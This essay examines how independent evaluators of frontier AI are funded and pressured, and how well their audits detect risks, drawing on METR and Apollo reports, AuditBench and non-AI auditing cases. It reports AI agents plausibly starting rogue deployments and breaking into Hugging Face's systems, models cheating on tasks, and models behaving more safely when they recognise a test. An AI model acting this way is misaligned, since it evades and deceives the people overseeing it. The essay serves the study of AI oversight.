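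Donations protect METR from losing a fee, but they create other dependencies. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The UK institute chose METR to review the institute's summer 2026 incident, in which AI agents acted against real people on the internet. METR's ban on money from AI companies does not cover support from a government institute it reviews, so readers must rely on METR's promise to disclose conflicts of interest in its reports.

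Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about METR's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's plans, and METR would probably get less access without it. It also means that if a test never leads to a report, hardly anyone knows it took place.

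### What METR conceded to four developers

The best evidence of how dependence affects an evaluator comes from METR. In February and March 2026, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

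METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, though they could not have made it very hard to shut down. This is a substantive finding about METR's own partners. Those companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

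In return, according to the report, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the release of its confidential information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were redacted without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

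METR was not taking money from the developers, but it attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with them. This is unusually direct evidence of pressure because it comes from the organisation that gave way to it. The admission doesn't show that the report's conclusions were wrong, and METR stands by them. An evaluator with no relationships to protect might also drop a claim it could not defend.

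The right to leave quietly could do more harm than the redactions. Suppose ten developers join such an exercise, three have a serious problem, and two of those three leave when they foresee the findings. The final report could be accurate in every sentence and still show the problem at only one of eight developers, or 12.5%, when 30% of the original ten had it. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot, but its terms would have prevented the public from finding out if one had.

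### Independence and assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues want to replace such negotiated arrangements with regular audits, in which outsiders with secure access to confidential information check a developer's claims and practices. Their paper appeared in January 2026 with 48 authors, some from METR and Apollo. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, which also tests models. Several authors could therefore gain work if audits became standard, although the rules they propose would also restrict their own organisations.

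Under these rules, pay must not depend on the result, and lead auditors must not have a direct financial stake in the company they audit. Audit firms must keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying too heavily on one client. The paper also calls for public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers.

The limit on the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client would be hard to meet. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor needs at least ten clients to keep each at or below 10%, and there are few leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. They also accept that a fixed fee is not enough if the auditor thinks future contracts or access depend on a favourable report. They wanted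 progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

The paper's other main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are the authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; requests to several versions of a model, and limited internal information | Abilities that are difficult to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
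| AAL-2 | Months; some view of the model's internals, company documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

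Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They placed the best existing work at AAL-1, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when they wrote.

The scale could make symbolic assurance harder, because an auditor who states the level must also state what the audit cannot detect. An AAL-1 auditor might write that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is a much narrower claim than saying the model is safe.

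The independence rules are weakest for the audits that rely most on trusting the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and need only make standard disclosures of conflicts. Waiting periods and limits on relying on one client begin at AAL-2, and the requirement that someone other than the audited company pay begins at AAL-3. Lighter rules save money on cheaper audits, and strict ones might exclude many of the few qualified people. But the audits developers can buy today therefore have the least protection against pressure.

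A standard called AEF-1, associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, already addresses some of these pressures. According to Brundage and colleagues, it is the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Brundage and colleagues also cite it in support of fees that don't depend on results and of evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write their own rules.

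If an evaluator discloses that it earns half its income from the company it praises, readers can discount its report, but the disclosure does not make the evaluator less dependent on the company. The fear of losing access, which was the pressure METR described in its pilot, is also harder to disclose than money.

### The developers' case

Even a developer with no wish to hide problems has security reasons for these arrangements. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run the model without any safeguards. A detailed account of how a tester defeated a safeguard could help an attacker do the same. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access, agree that many details should remain confidential.

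The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment complements a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, because staff know their own systems best. Outsiders can repeat the company's tests, check its reasoning, try their own methods or supply missing expertise. The Forum says assessors should prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it, and should receive only what they need.

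The dispute is mainly about who decides what that minimum is. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they are most likely to give useful results. A developer may judge this well, but it would also be deciding how closely outsiders examine it. The Forum accepts that assessors need independent judgement, and that some tests may require a version of the model with limited safety training. It also wants sustainable funding for assessors and admits that few organisations can do the work well.

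OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on the quality of the tests. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that lets it use tools, remember its progress and retry failed steps. A tester may miss a dangerous ability if the harness is poor or the limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) is too low. In one British test of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

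OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding tool. Since GPT-5, it has also let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning where they need it to check for deception. This is good evidence that working closely with a developer can help evaluators detect more risks, because an evaluator working alone would have to guess at the best set-up and would not see the reasoning.

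It is also evidence against the idea that developers always prefer weak tests. But their incentives probably vary by test. A high score for ability can advertise a product, while a successful attack on its safeguards only embarrasses the developer. OpenAI's advice on testing safeguards is accordingly more balanced. OpenAI warns that a weak attack can miss a serious flaw and that a tester with too large a budget may exaggerate one. Both warnings are reasonable, but a developer has more reason to repeat the second. OpenAI also wants evaluators to publish much more detail about their methods, where security and confidentiality allow.

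Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they test a model through the developer's own interface, the developer can see the questions and could prepare its next model for them. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). To keep their material hidden from each other, the two sides used hardware that can prove which software it is running, along with approved redactions of code. The method still required some trust in Google, and the pilot left some things unverified. If the method can be made to work routinely, confidentiality will be a weaker reason for refusing access.

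### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already has a public record of private AI audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of certain software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote. The audit must be no more than a year old when employers use the software, and they must publish information about it and notify job applicants (Mayuga, 2025).

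The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the impact ratio is 0.76 (38 ÷ 50). American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on 155 student investigators who checked 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to applicants. Gerchick et al. (2025) later tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

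These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers software that outweighs every other factor in a decision or can overrule a human's conclusion. Two employers could buy the same program, and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. Some employers may have used no such software, while others may have commissioned an audit and kept an unwelcome result private. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

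Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish. The fine for not publishing could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 might help a job applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, even if every auditor did careful work. A developer that can quietly withdraw from an evaluation could bias the public record of AI testing in the same way.

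The city's own checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

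Because a second team checked the same material, this case offers a rare chance to estimate a detection rate. If all 17 problems were real and included the one the city found, the city detected about 6% of them. If only five were real, it detected 20%. Both figures may be too high, because the comptroller's staff may also have missed some problems. The counts cover compliance with the law and don't show whether any program discriminated.

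There is little sign that concern for reputation caused the misses. The comptroller blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office, so following procedure might have improved detection. The department also depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their software.

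### When candour is good for an evaluator

An evaluator also needs people outside the company to believe it. A developer gains little from a favourable report by an evaluator nobody trusts, so even a paid evaluator has some reason to want a reputation for honesty. For an evaluator that relies on donations, an important finding can be the best way to attract them. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The following summer, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) opened with its finding about rogue deployments, which it could have played down if pleasing its partners had been its main concern.

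Donors who give because they fear that humans will lose control of AI may be more impressed by an alarming result than a reassuring one, which would make false alarms more likely. One of METR's corrections counts against this, because an organisation trying to frighten its donors would have had little reason to look for cheating by the model. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but cut the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks.

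Apollo has also published awkward results about a client. When it tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples the model showed signs of suspecting that its behaviour was being tested, compared with none in a control condition, which makes the good result less reassuring. OpenAI's playbook cites this finding and METR's correction as examples of useful reporting, which suggests that developers can also value candour. But OpenAI picked the examples, and they would not include reports that a developer had persuaded an evaluator to soften.

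Credibility may still be too weak an incentive. In the earlier example, a miss had a 20% chance of exposure and a finding earned the evaluator 2 units of credit. With the other numbers unchanged, the credit would have to exceed 5 units before a searching test benefited the evaluator more than a routine one. Readers can also judge candour more easily than skill. They can see that METR admitted to the redactions in its report, but not how many dangers its tests missed.

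## How can an outsider tell whether an evaluator detects real risks?

Nobody knows how many dangers a model has, so an outsider cannot calculate an evaluator's detection rate from the number it reports. If one evaluator lists 40 dangers and another lists 5, the first may have examined more dangerous models, split each problem into eight entries, or raised 35 false alarms.

Two teams that test the same model separately can better estimate its total number of problems, using the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10, so its detection rate is about 40% and the model has about 30 problems in all (12 ÷ 0.4). This method overestimates the detection rate and underestimates the total if some problems are easy for both teams to find and others are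 hard for both, because the lists then overlap more than they would by chance.

Testers rarely repeat each other's work in this way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects published test results in a common format, holds 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a test. For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party reported a result. The results are mostly scores rather than lists of problems, but they show how much testing can go unchecked.

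### Following findings to see who acted

One option is to follow what happened after evaluators reported a danger. Stephen Casper and three colleagues did this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the contents:

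1. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They classified 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible hazard that developers' own public safety frameworks would treat as credible.
3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which 179 findings met.
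4. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179. The company had to have made a definite change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to have documented the change publicly, with explicit attribution.

They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

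The 86% may overstate the share of dangers that companies ignored, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without attributing it to the finding, counts as not having responded. The rule is strict, but without attribution nobody can tell whether the company was already planning the change. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, 43% of the significant findings would remain unaddressed (77 ÷ 179).

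China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese developers and found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31. The companies could have tested the others privately, so the missing records in this survey are ambiguous too.

The Belfer study also leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately to developers. Developers may respond to those more often, since they can fix a flaw before release without public embarrassment. But a public response does not prove that the fix works. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert effort. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that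 OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute could not properly test the final version.

Even a complete record would measure how developers responded to findings, not how well evaluators detected risks. An evaluator that found one danger out of ten and got it fixed would have a perfect response rate, while one that found nine but was ignored would score zero. The study is better evidence about developers, who decide whether to act, than about evaluators' skill. It does suggest that even good tests often lead to no visible change, which makes them a poor safeguard.

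### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can count missed risks if they create the risks themselves. They train a model to have a flaw, give it to auditors without telling them what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. In an early trial in 2025, led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. But a trial with one flaw in one model is too small to give a general detection rate.

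Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked directly. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After questioning a model, the agent made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

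| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes varied passages for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a method of adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

An extra tool could therefore make the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from good evidence. Announcing a new tool does not show that an evaluator's staff find more with it.

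Detection also varied widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's records, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An evaluator with a respectable average might still miss nearly every flaw of one kind, so a useful trial would report results for each kind separately.

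The success rates reveal little about false alarms. A run counted as a success if any one of the ten guesses was right, even if the other nine were wrong. All 56 models also had a flaw, so the agent was never tested on a model without one.

False alarms would make an audit less informative. Suppose one model in five has a hidden flaw. If an auditor with a 58% detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 20% to about 9.5%. If the auditor also wrongly flags 30% of sound models, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%, and about two-thirds of the models it flags are sound. A trial of an evaluator should therefore include sound models without revealing how many.

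Success in a trial would not guarantee success in ordinary work either. Flaws that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident, and staff who know they are being graded may try harder than usual. *AuditBench* includes many runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours and are weak evidence about any others. The auditing agent and its targets are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so the rates could be higher or lower with current models.

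Still, this is the most direct measure available, because the organisers know the right answer. Meyer and Rowan describe hospitals that tried not to collect the kind of figure it would produce, so an evaluator's willingness to take part, and to publish a poor result, would also be informative.

### Comparing old assessments with later evidence

Incidents can also show what an evaluator missed or correctly foresaw. In its early 2026 pilot, METR concluded that developers' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and warned that such deployments could become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had turned a software storage tool into an improvised message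 board, and later reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the tool. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

METR's warning looks good in retrospect, but it is only loosely comparable to the Hugging Face attack. METR had assessed earlier models, and it is debatable whether the attack involved a rogue deployment. A claim that something could "plausibly" happen is also hard to disprove.

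Outsiders can grade probabilities more easily. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An evaluator that gave an incident a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens, while one that gave it 10% scores 0.81. Averaging the score over many forecasts would penalise habitual alarm as well as habitual reassurance. Separating skill from luck would take dozens of forecasts.

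After an incident, outsiders should check what each evaluator had examined. An evaluator has clearly missed a risk only if it looked for the danger and reported nothing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026 Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, so it would be unfair to count the gap as METR's failure.

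Known incidents are also a biased sample. Anthropic and Meta revealed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A developer that monitors its models badly may have fewer incidents to reveal. When a warning leads a developer to fix a danger in time, nothing happens, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

Researchers can find out what an evaluation missed, without waiting for an accident, by retesting an old model with better methods. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. A test called CyberSecEval 2 found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. Another project gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

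A retest can also reveal that a question format was too easy to show an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using a version that asked for one correct answer from a list. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) recount in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the test's designers later required models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 then scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

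Retesting requires a record of what the first tester did. *Evaluation Cards* compared 180 combinations of model and test that both a developer and an independent evaluator had reported. On average, the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. Readers could not tell from most of the independent evaluators' entries whether a different result came from a better method or just a different one.

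### What evaluators admit they could not establish

Some evaluators state the limits of their work before events expose them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that their review for METR was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. From this, a reader can judge that the review tested Anthropic's reasoning more than the facts behind it.

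But caveats are easy to write, and an evaluator can use them to avoid blame for almost any miss. It is more useful for the evaluator to state what result would have changed its mind. Reed and colleagues looked for this in three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed of their time. None of the reports concretely stated what would falsify its conclusions about the model's abilities, or gave full details of how testers had tried to draw those abilities out. Outsiders could also ask independent evaluators for this information.

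#### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent models forbidden requests disguised as role-play and measured how often the models responded safely. They also used another AI model to check each model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. The table compares results when the researchers gave no hint of a test with results when they told the model it was being formally evaluated.

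| Model | Safe responses, no hint | Safe responses, told of test | Recognised test, no hint | Recognised test, told of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 3% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 6% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% | 0% | 1% |

Larger models and those that reason before answering generally recognised tests more often. An evaluator that saw only DeepSeek-V3's safe answers under test conditions would have badly overestimated the model's safety elsewhere.

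Recognition may not explain all of the improvement. When Fan and colleagues gave Mistral Large a record of its five most recent test exchanges, it recognised the test 97% of the time and responded safely 92% of the time. When they added a false statement that nobody was testing it, recognition fell to 6%, but safe responses fell only to 72%. The model may still have recognised the test without mentioning it, or the earlier forbidden requests alone may have made its responses safer. Counting how often a model mentions a test is therefore an imperfect way to correct its score.

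Apollo Research faced this problem in early 2026 when it examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo could instead have reported that it had seen no serious misbehaviour, which would have reassured readers and given Apollo and its client a result to advertise.

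An evaluator could also refuse to draw a conclusion because nobody can prove an inconclusive report wrong. The refusal is more convincing if the evaluator says which experiment would settle the question and later tries to run it. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that behavioural tests can ever settle it completely. Such tests can catch a misaligned model misbehaving, but they cannot show that a model is aligned, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test and behave well.

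#### Publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own view. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks this would make it easier to identify competent evaluators and harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR explained its methods in that investigation but did not release its prompts or code.

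Published evidence is a good check on an evaluator's reasoning about what it examined, but a weaker check on its decisions about what to leave out. A report can present all its evidence and still omit the most important danger, so outsiders would need to see how the evaluator chose its tests as well as the results.

### Separating the possible causes of a low detection rate

If these measures show that an evaluator misses many risks, concern for reputation may be the reason, but weak testing methods or a lack of independence could also explain it. Huo (2026) reported critics' doubts about both the science of testing and evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, for NPR. Each explanation predicts something different.

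| Cause | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| Concern for reputation | The evaluator searches hardest where others could expose a miss, and searches harder once somebody starts to publicise misses |
| Capture | Its mistakes favour particular developers, especially those that provide money, jobs or access |
| Poor access | The same staff find much more as soon as developers let them see more |
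| Scarce resources | Extra time, staff or computing power improves detection in obscure areas as well as prominent ones |
| Immature science | Independent teams with ample money and full access miss the same flaws, and so do developers' own staff |

The planted-flaw tests are strong evidence that immature science can cause many misses by itself. The agent in *AuditBench* had no career, client or public standing to protect, and it could use tools that examined a model's internal activity. Even with its best set of tools, it failed in 42% of runs. A human evaluator who misses flaws at a similar rate may therefore have no motive to ignore them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

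The evidence on access is mixed. In the 2025 trial, only the team without the model's weights and training data failed, but in *AuditBench* the tools for examining a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. Access may help mainly when auditors know how to use it. In the GPT-5.5 case, the British institute had already broken the earlier safeguards, so the outcome was uncertain more because the final version was not properly tested than because the institute lacked skill.

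Capture should make an evaluator reluctant to contradict a developer, but METR has contradicted Anthropic even while receiving confidential material from it. METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. These published disagreements count against outright capture, although they do not rule out milder pressure of the kind METR has admitted.

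*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit option like the one in METR's pilot lets a developer prevent bad findings from appearing. This could make an honest evaluator look captured. To test for capture, outsiders would need the findings that evaluators gave developers privately, or at least a count of the assessments that developers ended early.

A trial with planted flaws could separate an evaluator's motives from its ability. Suppose an evaluator examines 20 models with one planted flaw each, mixed with sound ones. Its staff identify 12 of the flaws in confidential answers to the organisers, but mention only 8 of those in the reports they write for publication. Lack of skill cannot explain why they left out the 4 others they had found. They probably missed the remaining 8 flaws because of poor access, scarce resources or immature science, and the organisers could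 vary the access and time to see which matters most.

The organisers could then change who reads the reports. If staff leave out those 4 findings only when the developer will see their names, they are probably protecting that relationship. If they also leave them out when the model comes from a developer they will never deal with, they are more likely to be afraid of making a public mistake. Staff could also be cautious because they sincerely want stronger evidence before publishing, so the organisers should ask them how confident they are in each finding and compare findings with equal confidence ratings.

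Reputation may also affect what staff look for. To test this, the organisers could plant half the flaws where standard tests would find them and half elsewhere, and let staff divide their own time. Staff would have the same access, money and methods whether their names will appear on the report or the results are anonymous. If they spend more time on standard tests when they are named, they are probably choosing those tests because they are easier to defend.

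## Which institutional designs reward substantive findings?

If an evaluator omits findings for fear of losing a client, it should report more of them once the client can no longer choose or dismiss it. Four economists tested this idea on the auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Their experiment is the strongest evidence so far that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report.

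### Auditors whom polluters could not choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Originally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). This was less than the measurements cost to take, so auditors were presumably inventing some of them. They did so despite strict rules that barred them from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed their licences to be revoked for a false report. The state's pollution regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed most of them as a formality.

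The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The table relates each of the new system's four changes to the worked example, in which searching is worthwhile if h × d × (R + q × B − C) > V.

| Change | How it worked | Effect in the worked example |
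|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept the choice | Lowers C, the cost of a disputed finding |
| Payment from a central pool | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to pay for real measurements | Lowers C further, because the plant could not withhold the fee |
| Repeat checks | Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks | Raises q, the chance that a miss comes to light |
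| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees, and the others 40,000 or 35,000 | Raises R, the credit for a true finding, and lowers V, the credit for a routine report |

Engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often by placing them just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution for plants under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill.

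About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect also depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

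The separate effect of each of the four changes is unknown because every plant under the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. A higher fee without repeat checks would only have raised auditors' income, and repeat checks would have done little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. The bonus may have had its own effect, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, but something else might have changed at the same time.

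In the worked example, two changes can also make searching worthwhile together when neither is enough alone. In the first row, a miss had a 20% chance of exposure, a dispute meant a loss of 3 for the evaluator, and searching gained it 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a routine report. Reducing the loss from a dispute to 1 raises the gain from searching to 0.15, as does doubling the chance of exposure to 40%. Making both changes raises it to 0.25, which is more than a routine report gains.

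The experiment may have been too short to reveal some problems. Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers who did the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so that officials could not influence who audited whom. J-PAL's account of the statewide scheme does not report any new measurement of the auditors' honesty.

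### Assigning, paying and scoring AI evaluators

To copy the Gujarat system, a public body could charge developers a levy, pay evaluators from it, and assign them to models by lottery. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, but few organisations can test advanced AI, and some of them specialise. The body would need a separate lottery for each subject so that it did not assign hacking experts to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn how a client works. These would save effort, but they would also give the evaluator and the developer's staff time to become friends.

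The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private assessment industry is necessary. It argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government team could assess them faster than private assessors who had to start from nothing. A government team would not fear losing a client, but ministers could still cut its budget. Choosing evaluators by lottery has a similar weakness if the body running the lottery can remove them from the list, because they would then be reluctant to embarrass that body.

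Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to apply to AI than assigning them at random. An engineer can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but a second team testing an AI model may miss the same hidden ability as the first. Organisers could instead plant flaws in some models, so that they know the right answer in advance. They could slip these models into an evaluator's ordinary work and base part of its fee on whether it finds the flaws.

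A bonus for every danger reported would encourage false alarms, so the fee should also fall when the evaluator flags a sound model. Suppose the evaluator gains G for reporting a real flaw and loses L for a false alarm. If it thinks a flaw is real with probability p, it gains on average by reporting when p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L). This threshold is 20% when G is 4 and L is 1, and 50% when G and L are equal. With no penalty, the evaluator gains by reporting every suspicion. The funder therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch more flaws. The bonus in Gujarat avoided the simplest version of this problem because it rewarded agreement with a second reading, not the number of violations reported.

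Evaluators could also prepare for the trials. If organisers keep planting the same kinds of flaw, evaluators will learn to look for those and neglect others, much as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could take risks that their published stress test did not capture. To prevent this, organisers would have to invent new kinds of flaw for every round and keep them secret. Even then, they could plant only the kinds that somebody had already imagined.

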